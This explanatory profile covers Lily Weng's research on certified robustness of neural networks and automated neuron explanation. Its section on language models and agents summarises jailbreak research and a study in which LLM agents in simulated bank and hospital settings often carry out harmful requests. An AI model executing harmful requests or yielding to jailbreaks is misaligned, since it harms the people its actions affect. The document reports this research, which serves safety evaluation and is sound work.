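# Lily Weng on neuron explanation, concept bottlenecks and certified robustness

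## Who is Lily Weng, and what does she mean by trustworthy AI?

Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng is an assistant professor at the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute of the University of California San Diego, where she leads the Trustworthy Machine Learning Lab. She studies neural networks, the layered programs that learn from examples and underlie most of today's AI. Slightly altering an image can change a network's answer, and people who rely on the answer usually can't see how the network reached it. To address these problems, Weng and her co-authors have built methods that measure or prove how large a change a network can withstand (its robustness) and methods that describe its inner workings in words (interpretability).

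Weng trained in electrical engineering, earning a bachelor's degree at National Taiwan University in 2011 and a master's in 2013, according to her faculty page, UC San Diego's *Lily Weng*. She then went to MIT, where she finished a doctorate in 2020 under Luca Daniel. Her thesis, *Evaluating robustness of neural networks* (2020), was motivated by the fact that researchers had devised many ways to fool a network but had few comprehensive measures of how hard it was to fool. The thesis brings together a robustness score called CLEVER, three algorithms that compute proven limits on robustness (Fast-Lin, CROWN and CNN-Cert) and a probabilistic variant, PROVEN. She tested them on standard image collections, from handwritten digits to the large photograph set ImageNet. Before moving to San Diego, she spent a year at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. The biography printed with her Stanford talk, *Toward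 Trustworthy AI* (2025), also lists internships at Google DeepMind, IBM Research and Mitsubishi Electric Research Lab.

### Neurons, concepts and explanations

A neuron, or unit, is one component of a network that outputs a single number for each input. That number is its activation. Suppose a neuron outputs 7.2 for a photograph of a zebra, 6.8 for a striped shirt and 0.3 for a grey horse. After a few hundred more photographs with the same pattern, one might guess that the neuron responds to stripes. (In image networks a "neuron" is usually a channel, a small filter that the network slides across the whole picture; researchers condense its many outputs into one number.)

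Here, "striped" is a concept, which means a short text that describes what a neuron responds to. To check the guess, someone has to mark which photographs show stripes, and doing this by hand for thousands of neurons and thousands of candidate words is impractical. CLIP can do the matching instead. OpenAI trained this model on pairs of images and captions to score how well any text matches any image. For the zebra photograph, "a striped animal" should score well above "a red car". Weng's group uses these scores in CLIP-Dissect, its tool for naming neurons automatically.

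Explanations of a neural network can be post-hoc or built into its design. A post-hoc explanation is made after the fact, for a network that wasn't built to be readable. If a network labels a photograph "duck", for instance, a second program might colour in the pixels around the head as the ones that mattered most. A network that is interpretable by design, such as a concept bottleneck model, might first score "has a flat beak" and "has webbed feet", then compute "duck" from those scores alone, so that anyone can read the reasons off the model itself. Post-hoc explanations can be plausible without being faithful, that is, without matching what the network computed. The pixels around the head may have mattered, but the picture doesn't show whether the network used the beak, the eye or the water behind them.

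### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The final layer of an image classifier normally has one neuron per class, and the classifier picks the class whose neuron has the highest value. An article on Robohub, a robotics news site, gives the example of a network classifying a picture of a cat. If a tiny change to the picture makes the "dog" neuron's value higher than the "cat" neuron's, the changed picture is an adversarial example. The margin is the "cat" value minus the "dog" value, and the classification stays "cat" as long as the margin is positive.

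A successful attack on a network gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest harmful modification. Suppose a network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, both equal to 1, and the margin is 3*a* − *b* − 1, which equals 1. An attacker may shift each input by at most ε. Lowering only *a* reduces the margin to 1 − 3ε, which becomes negative when ε exceeds one third, so the smallest harmful change is no larger than about 0.33. But raising *b* as well reduces the margin to 1 − 4ε, and this attack succeeds when ε is just above 0.25. Judging the network by the first attack alone would therefore overestimate its robustness.

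A guarantee requires a lower limit on the size of change that can flip the answer. A quick analysis might use only the fact that neither input has a weight larger than 3, so the margin can fall by at most 6ε. No attack can then flip the answer with a change smaller than one sixth, or about 0.17. A proof of this kind is called a certificate. Its limit is pessimistic, since the true value is 0.25, but a hospital or a carmaker could rely on it. Better attacks bring the upper limit down, and sharper analysis raises the lower one. An attack that finds nothing changes neither limit, because a better attack may still succeed.

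IBM Research's slides for a talk on the CLEVER score, *How CLEVER is your neural network?*, draw the same contrast between research programmes. Some test a set of attacks against a set of defences and rank the results, at the risk that somebody games the ranking, while others seek certificates that hold against any attack of limited strength. The toy case was easy because its margin is a single weighted sum. *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2021) points out that a network with no nonlinear operations always reduces to such a sum, because all its weights can be multiplied together. Real networks apply nonlinear operations between layers, and Fast-Lin and CROWN quickly bound the effect of these operations.

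### What she asks of AI

Weng states her aims most plainly in UC San Diego Today's *How Trustworthy is AI?* (2025), an interview for the spring 2025 issue of the university's magazine. She wants an AI system to show "what it does and how it makes a decision", so that people can monitor or audit it for bias. She also wants it to be robust to both ordinary noise and deliberate manipulation. She said the opacity of deep networks preoccupies her lab, because a network can pass its tests and work well but still make unexpected errors in some situations. Health care is the application that excites her most, but she said that "a major bottleneck is trustworthiness" there, because the risks are far higher than with a chatbot and the safety requirements are correspondingly strict.

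The audit argument holds only if the explanations are faithful, because an auditor who reads a wrong explanation of a loan model or a diagnostic tool is worse off than one who knows that the model is opaque. Weng seems well aware of this, since much of her group's recent work tests explanations, including its own.

She made a related complaint when the US National Science Foundation funded her project on interpretable networks with robustness guarantees. In UC San Diego Today's *Making Everyday AI Safe and Trustworthy*, she argued that current methods highlight important input features, such as pixels, but give no deeper understanding of how the model processes information. The project aims to provide explanations as text concepts, some of them built into the network by design. Its hoped-for uses include finding faults faster and intervening sooner when a system in a high-stakes setting goes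 wrong. In UC San Diego Today's *UC San Diego Assistant Professor Recognized with Intel Rising Star Faculty Award*, she added fairness across race, gender and socioeconomic status to the aims. All three news stories come from the university itself, and none reports a trial in a clinic or a car, so the medical and driving examples are hopes for the work.

She does not discuss regulation or long-run risk from AI in these pieces. The agenda for a July 2026 meeting in San Diego, the Council on Competitiveness' *Competitiveness Conversations Across America* (2026), lists her on a panel about balancing fast innovation with safety and accountability, but it includes only the panel's questions.

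Weng connected the two halves of her work in the abstract for her New Faculty Highlights talk at the AAAI conference, *Towards Trustworthy Deep Learning* (2024), where she called robust and interpretable machine learning "two vital components" of trustworthy deep learning. Under robustness, she listed work going back to 2017: CLEVER, the certification algorithms, and SingleProp, a training method that makes networks harder to fool and trains up to 13.5 times faster than earlier methods built on verification bounds. Under interpretability, she listed CLIP-Dissect and a concept bottleneck model that needs no hand-labelled concepts.

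The abstract mostly treats interpretability and robustness as separate topics. The one item that combines them, which she mentions only briefly, is an evaluation of how robust neuron explanations are. Oikarinen's *Publications* page lists the paper, *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023), by Divyansh Srivastava, Tuomas Oikarinen and Weng. If an explanation can be disrupted as easily as a classification, interpretability also needs tools from robustness research, and this is probably the best reason to treat the two as a single programme.

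The balance between them has shifted. Shortly before joining UC San Diego, Weng wrote on her homepage, *Welcome to Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng's Homepage!*, that she hoped to make AI systems "more robust, reliable, trustworthy and safer". Her 2025 biography adds "explainable" to the same list.

### Collaborators, students and meetings

The robustness work grew out of a small group around MIT. Huan Zhang and Weng shared first authorship of the 2018 CROWN paper, written with Pin-Yu Chen, Cho-Jui Hsieh and Luca Daniel. Zhang, Hsieh and Daniel also co-wrote the Fast-Lin paper, which had eight authors and earned an oral presentation that year at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, according to *Tsui-Wei Weng*, a publications page from the University of Texas' Center for Big Data Analytics.

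Tuomas Oikarinen has worked with Weng on both robustness and interpretability. Oikarinen was an undergraduate at MIT, became Weng's doctoral student at UC San Diego, and wrote a 2021 paper with her and Daniel on making reinforcement-learning agents robust before turning to interpretability. Oikarinen is first author of five of the nine papers Weng cited for her Stanford talk on 31 July 2025. The talk had three parts: automated tools for reading networks, architectures that are readable from the start, and a common framework for judging explanations of neurons. Certified robustness was not one of them. Weng has also kept in contact with her first university, National Taiwan University. Its notice for prospective interns, *Lily Weng*, lists automated interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI safety as the lab's directions, and the lab asks interns to commit for at least a year.

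In April 2026 she was one of eight organisers of a workshop in Rio de Janeiro at ICLR, another of the field's main conferences. The call for papers, ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, reads like a version of her own agenda for a wider community. It asked for models that are interpretable, robust and aligned from training to deployment, and its topics ranged from concept bottlenecks and formal verification to the safety of language-model agents. The organisers accepted 20 papers for short talks and 124 as posters. Those numbers show that the theme is popular, but they are less informative about whether the researchers share a method.

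### Language models and agents

Her group has recently extended its safety work to language models. In 2025, Chung-En Sun, Weng and others published a study known as ADV-LLM on jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to comply with requests it should refuse. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) studied agents, which are language models that can use tools to send email, move money or run code. Safety tests usually make the harmful request the first one in a session, and Sun and colleagues asked whether it matters when the request comes.

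They built 16 simulated settings, among them a bank account and a hospital portal, and wrote 400 harmful requests. Before each request, the agent completed zero to twenty ordinary tasks unrelated to safety, such as checking a balance. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then judged whether the agent had done harm or meant to. All seven models acted safely more often after twenty tasks than after none, by 9 to 52 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely in 5.7% of cases at the start of a session, 38.8% after one task and 57.8% after twenty. Gemma-4-26B, the safest of the seven, rose from 82.9% to 91.8%.

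This result is odd because a run of obedient behaviour might be expected to make an agent more obedient. To find the cause, the researchers kept the ordinary requests from earlier in the conversation but replaced the agent's replies with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I can help". The Llama model's safety rate rose to 92%, far above the figure with real replies. Some of that gain may have come from the model using its tools less, which gave it fewer chances to misuse them. The same substitution cut its score on a test of ordinary tool use from 78% to 50%, because it learned from the conversation to answer in words instead of using tools. The main finding still holds, however, because after real tasks no model lost more than four points on either of two tool-use tests.

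Sun and colleagues suspect that a history of tasks brings out a more cautious "agent persona". They show that a model's internal state as it begins to reply predicts with over 90% accuracy whether it will act safely, and that this state shifts toward the safe side for the same harmful requests as ordinary tasks accumulate. They have not established what causes the shift, but they recommend having an agent do five to ten routine tasks before users reach it. A safety instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that sets up the agent, raised safety throughout, but the gap between agents with and without a task history remained.

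The advice is easy to follow, but its benefit is limited. On an outside benchmark with subtler harmful requests, the average gain was 8 points, and even after twenty tasks the models acted safely in only 39 to 59% of cases. All seven models were open, so the team could run and inspect them, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. The paper remarks that the weakness exists in all deployed agents, but its data don't establish that.

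Weng also leads work on the independent evaluation of agents at a new UC San Diego centre, together with Tauhidur Rahman, Haojian Jin and Rose Yu. The centre's plans include an open-source testbed for these evaluations. Fox reported in *UC San Diego Launches Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence* (October 2026) that the centre starts with $1 million over three years and a further $250,000 in shared computing.

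## How can one prove that a small change will not fool a network?

Weng's early work was about the lower limit on robustness, the size of change below which no attack can succeed. Her CLEVER score estimates this limit and works on classifiers of full-size photographs. Fast-Lin and CROWN prove a limit, but for smaller networks, and the limit they prove is usually much lower than CLEVER's estimate.

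### CLEVER: estimating a safe radius

CLEVER is based on how steeply the margin can fall. The gradient of the margin lists its slope with respect to each input, and the gradient's norm is the fastest the margin can fall per unit of change. If the norm is at most L everywhere near the input, a change of size d lowers the margin by at most L × d, so the network's answer does not change while d is smaller than the margin divided by L. For example, with a margin of 2 and a largest gradient norm of 4, the safe radius is 0.5. With several rival classes, one computes a radius for each and keeps the smallest.

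Most of the experiments measure the size of a change by ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, or ℓ2, the straight-line length of the whole change. For ℓ∞, the matching gradient norm is the sum of the slopes' absolute values. The earlier two-input example, with margin 3*a* − *b* − 1, has slopes 3 and −1, so the norm is 4. Dividing its margin of 1 by 4 gives a radius of 0.25, which is exactly the true limit.

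In a real network the gradient varies from point to point, and the bound depends on the largest gradient norm anywhere in the neighbourhood. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 input values, too many for an exhaustive search, so Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use sampling in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. In each of 500 batches, they draw 1,024 random points around the image, compute the gradient norm at each and keep the largest.

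Even the largest of 500 maxima may fall short of the true peak, so the researchers estimate the peak using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. The maxima of large samples can approach only three families of distribution, and one of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper limit. The researchers fit this distribution to the 500 maxima and use its upper limit as the estimate of L. The CLEVER score is the margin divided by that estimate, capped at the radius of the region they sampled.

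They tested the score on eleven networks against two strong attacks, which succeeded on every image. With randomly chosen target classes, the average ℓ2 score for the ImageNet network ResNet-50 was 0.299, and the attack by Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of 0.647. The figures for MobileNet were 0.439 and 0.603. The score also fell when a defence made a network easier to fool. Capping the activations of a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, lowered the score from 0.072 to 0.045 and reduced the change the attack needed.

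On Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, the ℓ2 score for 15 to 25% of images, depending on the target class, was larger than a change that had already fooled the network. This should have been a warning, because a true lower limit can never exceed the size of a successful attack. The score was wrong for those images, though mostly by a small amount.

### Goodfellow's staircase and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the error can be arbitrarily large. His example places a staircase function in front of a fragile network. The function rounds each input value up to the next of 255 levels, which hardly changes the images and leaves the network as fragile as before. But a staircase is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient at a randomly chosen point is almost certainly zero. CLEVER therefore gives the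 network a very high score, as if its output were constant.

The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps but allows steep ramps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a ramp. The narrower the ramps are, the less likely a sample is to land on one. Goodfellow concluded that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Rounding inside a computer can unintentionally flatten gradients in the same way, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

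Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They argued that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know whether the network contains a staircase. If it does, the designers can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from research on attacks. They pass the image through the staircase as usual, but compute the gradient as if the staircase had returned its input unchanged. This is nearly true, and it gives a usable gradient.

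They tried this with 100 images on DenseNet, a 121-layer ImageNet network. For the runner-up class, usually the easiest target, the average score was 0.142 without a defence. It fell to 0.102 when they cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and to 0.115 with JPEG compression, so masking the gradients had not inflated the score.

This works when the evaluator knows about the masking layer and can replace it with something similar. Goodfellow had already conceded that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that case. The reply also notes that CLEVER uses the class scores from before the final squashing step, where gradients often vanish. Neither measure helps against unnoticed masking deeper in the network. The experiment also can't show that 0.102 is correct, because nobody knows DenseNet's true limit. CLEVER remains a useful estimate for large networks, but it can't prove that a small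 change will not fool them.

### Fast-Lin: two parallel lines around each ReLU

Reluplex, a solver from 2017, can find the exact size of the smallest change that fools a network, but it may take hours for a single input to a network with 300 neurons. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a faster method that computes a lower bound on that size. Any change smaller than the bound provably cannot fool the network.

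The obstacle is the ReLU, the most common nonlinear operation in these networks. It passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Fast-Lin first fixes a size of change ε and works out the range [l, u] of values that can reach each ReLU in the first layer. This is exact, because those values are weighted sums of the inputs. If the whole range is positive, the ReLU does nothing, and if it is all negative, the output is zero. Only a ReLU whose range straddles zero needs an approximation, and Fast-Lin encloses it between two parallel lines:

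u/(u − l) · y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range, and the lower line passes through the origin with the same slope.

Each neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of these outputs. To find its lowest possible value, Fast-Lin substitutes the lower line wherever the weight is positive and the upper line wherever it is negative. This gives a weighted sum of the original inputs, whose minimum is its value at the unchanged input minus ε times the matching norm of its coefficients. Fast-Lin finds the highest value the same way. These two values are the range [l, u] for the next ReLU, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the margin. If the lower limit on the margin is positive, no change up to ε can flip the answer. A binary search then finds the largest ε that passes this test.

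The two lines have the same slope, so the upper and lower limits have the same coefficients, and bounding a layer takes about as much computation as running it. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter derived the same layer-by-layer procedure through linear programming, as the Fast-Lin paper acknowledges.

The paper's second algorithm, Fast-Lip, is the certified counterpart of CLEVER. It computes a proven upper bound on the gradient norm from the worst combination of active and inactive ReLUs, then divides the margin by that bound. Fast-Lip beat Fast-Lin on some two-layer networks when the size of a change was measured as the sum of all pixel changes, but it became very loose on deep networks.

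### CROWN: other activations and a movable lower line

Some networks use smooth S-shaped functions such as tanh or the sigmoid instead of the ReLU. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) noted that two lines can stand in for any function that fits between them, and that the lines needn't be parallel. When the input range lies on one side of zero, an S-curve bends in only one direction, so a chord bounds it on one side and a tangent on the other. When the range straddles zero, CROWN draws a tangent from each end of the curve.

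The same freedom helps with ReLUs. CROWN keeps Fast-Lin's upper line but lets the lower line have any slope between 0 and 1. Fast-Lin is the special case where that slope is u/(u − l). By default, CROWN sets the slope to 1 when u is at least as large as −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU.

Both papers used the same test images and random target classes for their larger networks, so their figures are comparable. The table shows average ℓ∞ limits, with a dash where the papers give no figure. MNIST is the collection of handwritten digits.

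| Network | Fast-Lin (proof) | CROWN (proof) | CLEVER (estimate) | Exact | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0309 | – | 0.0428 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 0.0793 | – | 0.1303 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 0.0112 | – | 0.0218 |

On the smallest network, the limit Fast-Lin proved was about 40% of the true one, and it ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. Its limits were usually about 10% lower than those from methods that solve linear programs, but it was 33 to 14,000 times faster. On the larger networks, CROWN's limits were 19 to 26% higher than Fast-Lin's, and it took about twice as long, at 17 seconds per image on one processor core for the seven-layer network. Zhang and colleagues found that Reluplex was orders of magnitude slower than CROWN on small networks. Smooth activations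 added about 20% to CROWN's running time.

The certificates are sound but weak for deep networks. In the last row, the attack needs a change about 13 times larger than the largest one CROWN can rule out. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, CROWN's limit is less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. Some of this looseness is unavoidable. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the size of the smallest harmful change to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons and size is the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs. This is a worst-case result, so a fast method may still do well on many networks.

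### A worked bound

A small example shows how the choice of lines decides whether there is a proof. Let the margin be

0.8 + ReLU(x₁ + 0.2x₂) − ReLU(x₁)

where each input may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 0.6, for instance at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, so the answer is safe.

Plain interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU separately. The first is at least 0 and the second at most 1, which gives a lower bound of 0.8 + 0 − 1 = −0.2. This proves nothing, because the calculation doesn't account for both ReLUs depending on x₁, which prevents them from reaching those extremes together.

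Fast-Lin keeps track of how both ReLUs depend on x₁. The first ReLU's input ranges from −1.2 to 1.2 and the second's from −1 to 1, so both slopes are 0.5. The margin adds the first ReLU, so its lower bound uses that ReLU's lower line, 0.5x₁ + 0.1x₂. The margin subtracts the second ReLU, so the bound uses that ReLU's upper line, 0.5x₁ + 0.5. The x₁ terms cancel, and the margin is at least 0.3 + 0.1x₂. This never falls below 0.2, which proves that no allowed change can fool the network.

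CROWN's default does worse here. Since u equals −l for the first ReLU, the lower line gets slope 1 and becomes x₁ + 0.2x₂. The lower limit on the margin is then 0.3 + 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂, which can fall to −0.4. A slope of 0 would give −0.2. The default picks the line that fits each ReLU most closely, but the final limit depends on how the errors of different ReLUs add up or cancel in later layers. CROWN improves on Fast-Lin only on average. Later tools search for the slope, and here the search would settle on 0.5 and recover the proof.

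Even the best slope gives a lower bound of only 0.2, while the true minimum is 0.6. Splitting the problem into two cases closes this gap. If x₁ is positive or zero, the second ReLU returns x₁, and CROWN's default lines give a minimum of 0.6. If x₁ is negative, the second ReLU returns 0, and the minimum is 0.8. The smaller of the two, 0.6, is the exact answer.

### What grew out of CROWN

The verifier α,β-CROWN automates both remedies. Its developers explain in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that the α part adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, and the β part applies the conditions from each split ("this neuron is active") when computing the bounds. Later additions rule out impossible combinations and extend the splitting to other nonlinear functions. The tool came first of seven in 2025 and first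 of thirteen in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The ranking is meaningful because a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

Weng was a joint first author, with Huan Zhang, on CROWN, the basis for this work. Zhang has since led the work on α,β-CROWN and now advises its team at the University of Illinois. The award notice from VNN-COMP (2021) lists nine people behind the tool, including Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh from the original CROWN group, but not Weng. She isn't on the 2025 or 2026 teams either.

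The results of the 2026 competition also give some idea of how well the early method works by itself. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain baseline, came ninth. It looks for an attack, then tries CROWN, then CROWN with adjusted slopes, and never splits. The runner-up, Vibecheck, combines α-CROWN-style slope adjustment with splitting. Its two developers built it with Claude Code in two months.

Proofs can still take a lot of computing time, even with the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers specifically for certification and gave the verifier 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks, including 14% of the tasks for the hardest model. The two CIFAR-10 models trained to withstand shifts of up to 8 of 255 brightness steps per pixel classified 57 to 58% of unaltered images correctly, but the verifier could certify only about 35% against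 such shifts. Ordinary training gives far higher accuracy on this dataset, so these models give up accuracy to make certification possible.

Goodfellow's point about computers also applies to certificates, though less strongly, because many verifiers use exact real arithmetic in their proofs, while a running network rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for inputs so close to the boundary that rounding determines the answer. Verifiers can also contain bugs. The α,β-CROWN team contributed test problems with well-hidden counterexamples to catch verifiers that report a proof of something false.

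### Other guarantees

Weng and her co-authors have adapted certification to other networks and other kinds of change. CNN-Cert gives the same guarantee as CROWN for networks with convolutions, pooling and shortcut connections, and POPQORN gives it for recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step. Semantify-NN certifies against a range of rotations, hues or brightness levels instead of arbitrary pixel changes. Another method certifies that small errors in the network's weights won't change its answer for a fixed input. PROVEN assumes random noise instead of a worst-case attacker, and can certify a larger radius because it guarantees the answer only with a stated probability, such as 99.99%.

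The group used the bounds when training reinforcement-learning agents. The certificate covers the agent's choice of action at a single step when its observations are slightly wrong, but doesn't by itself guarantee a good outcome over a whole game or journey. SingleProp, the fast training method, produces networks for which a verifier can prove more, though it offers no new kind of guarantee. Randomized smoothing, which other researchers introduced and Weng's group later extended, replaces the classifier's answer with a majority vote over its answers for many noisy copies of the input. The method scales to ImageNet, but its certificate applies to the vote, not the original network, and holds only with high statistical confidence because the votes are a sample.

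## How can a neuron's role be put into words, and how can the words be checked?

A certificate guarantees that a network's answer will hold, but it doesn't explain how the network reached it. For that, researchers try to work out what individual neurons respond to, and the first automatic methods needed a lot of human labelling. Network Dissection, from 2017, uses Broden, a collection of images in which every pixel is labelled with the concepts it belongs to. It takes the regions where a neuron's activation is in its top 0.5% and finds the concept whose labelled regions overlap with them most, measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. MILAN, from 2022, trains a captioning model on descriptions that people wrote after looking at the images that activated each neuron most. Network Dissection can only name concepts in its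 labels, and MILAN's descriptions are often wrong or too vague.

### CLIP-Dissect

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs neither kind of labelling. It starts with the network, a set of unlabelled images and a list of candidate concepts, usually the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores every image against every concept. The network then processes the same images, and the researchers record each neuron's average activation over each image. The neuron's label is the concept whose CLIP scores best match its activations. Weng's group later reused this matching to train concept bottleneck models.

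The method depends heavily on how one measures the match. The researchers' preferred measure is SoftWPMI, a soft version of weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI). A concept *t* scores well if CLIP finds it in most of the neuron's top images and it doesn't fit the layer's other neurons equally well:

score(*t*) = Σₓ log(1 + m(x) · (p(*t*|x) − 1)) − log p(*t*)

Here p(*t*|x) is the probability CLIP assigns to *t*, out of all the concepts in the list, for image x. m(x) is the probability that x is one of the neuron's typical images. The researchers set it to 0.998 for the most activating image, lower it steadily to 0.97 for the hundredth, and use 0 for the rest, so those images add nothing to the sum. p(*t*) estimates how well *t* would fit a typical neuron in the layer, so the last term penalizes words that fit almost everything.

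In the older WPMI, m(x) is always 0 or 1, so a single top image can rule out a concept if CLIP gives that concept a probability near zero. If m(x) is 0.97, the number inside the logarithm can't fall below 0.03, which limits how much one odd image can lower the concept's score.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels on output neurons, whose correct label is the class name. On the ImageNet network ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect named 95% of them correctly when it chose among the 1,000 class names, compared with 87% for WPMI and 16% for plain cosine similarity. They also compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on a second network, trained to recognise places, using 267 output neurons whose names appear in Broden. CLIP-Dissect got 58% right and Network Dissection 44%, although only Network Dissection used Broden's labels. CLIP-Dissect was also faster. It labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in 3 minutes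 50 seconds, while MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection more than four hours.

The method can name things that don't appear in the images it uses. Using CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs, it gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons. It can do this because it compares patterns of scores. One picture of another animal may look slightly more like a beagle than the next, and both CLIP and the beagle neuron can respond to the difference.

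Labels for hidden neurons are harder to check because nobody knows the right answer. Two evaluators judged whether the label matched the ten most activating images for each of 500 random neurons in two networks. A "yes" counted as 1, a "maybe" as 0.5 and a "no" as 0, and the average was 0.655. The paper describes this as a good match for 65.5% of neurons, but the figure includes half credit for each "maybe". Layer averages ranged from 0.41 to 0.815. In a later crowd study, the labels scored 3.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.61 for randomly chosen words.

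Oikarinen and Weng list three limits of CLIP-Dissect. It ignores where in the picture a neuron is active, so it can confuse a feature with the object that usually carries it. It labelled one early neuron "zebra" when the neuron was probably detecting stripes, and it missed another that responds to white backgrounds. It also depends on CLIP, which may have learned little about specialist material such as astronomical images. And a single word can't describe a neuron that does different things at different levels of activation.

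### Several concepts, or a whole phrase

Describing a neuron only by the images that activate it most can miss most of what it does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off ResNet-50's neurons one at a time and measured how the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most, which are the only ones CLIP-Dissect's SoftWPMI uses, accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for only 31%. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responded to dog-like animals, and existing methods missed the dogs.

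Their alternative, Linear Explanations, describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For the snow neuron, the sum begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To find the weights, they first estimate how likely each concept is to appear in each image. The estimates can come from existing labels or from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that scores each concept separately, so several can score highly for the same image. A regression that favours few nonzero weights then narrows down the candidates, and a step-by-step search adds up to ten concepts, stopping when another would barely improve the prediction.

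The advantage of a weighted sum is that it predicts a number, which can be compared with the neuron's real activation. Oikarinen and Weng call this test simulation. A different SigLIP model estimates how strongly each concept in the explanation appears in 10,000 new images, and they compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. On ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.38 for Linear Explanations, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.09 for MILAN.

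Much of this gain comes from longer explanations. When the group later restricted Linear Explanations to one concept per neuron, its correlation on the same network was 0.24, which is still better than CLIP-Dissect, but by much less. A stricter test in the 2024 paper replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the network's errors change. A perfect explanation would score 1, and always predicting the neuron's average would score 0. Linear Explanations scored 0.07 and the older methods at most about 0.02, so even the best method's descriptions leave out most of what a neuron contributes.

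*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, which instead produces a richer phrase from the images that activate a neuron most. The method adds crops of the most active regions to these images, which restores some information about location. A captioning model describes the images, and GPT-3.5 summarizes what the captions have in common as five candidate descriptions. An image generator then draws ten pictures for each candidate, and the network processes them. The method selects a description whose pictures activate the neuron strongly and resemble its original top images. The synthetic pictures help separate what the neuron detects from things that merely tend to appear alongside it in the original images.

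Crowd workers compared four descriptions of each neuron and chose this method's as the best 51% of the time for ResNet-50 and 55% for a second network. CLIP-Dissect came second with 23% and 19%. However, the workers saw only the ten images that activated each neuron most.

Bai and colleagues also applied the method to a network that classifies land use from satellite images. When they removed the 30% of neurons in one layer labelled "pink" or "purple", accuracy fell from 95% to 24%. Removing the 42% labelled "fishing" did not change accuracy. They conclude that the network relies on spurious colour cues, but colour may be a legitimate clue in a satellite image, and we can't tell which is true from the labels alone. The "fishing" result is more useful because it identifies a large group of neurons that the classifier doesn't need.

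### The "pets" neuron

By 2025, papers on neuron explanations used many different scores to show that their descriptions were good. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) brought 19 earlier studies into one framework, NeuronEval. Each study computes a score from the neuron's activations on a set of inputs and a list of which inputs show the described concept.

Their example has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron is active on the first three. Recall is the share of pictures activating the neuron that also show the concept, and precision is the share of pictures showing the concept that also activate the neuron.

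| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. Precision can't distinguish "pet" from "dog", since the neuron is active on every dog. Only IoU gives "pet", the correct answer, a higher score than both alternatives.

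The researchers turned these two mistakes into general tests. The missing-labels test takes a neuron's correct concept and deletes each of its labels with 50% probability, as if the explanation were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds false labels to random inputs until twice as many inputs are labeled with the concept, as if the explanation were too broad. Any reasonable metric's score should fall in both cases. To pass, a metric's score had to fall noticeably for more than 90% of neurons, both in real vision and language models and in idealized simulations.

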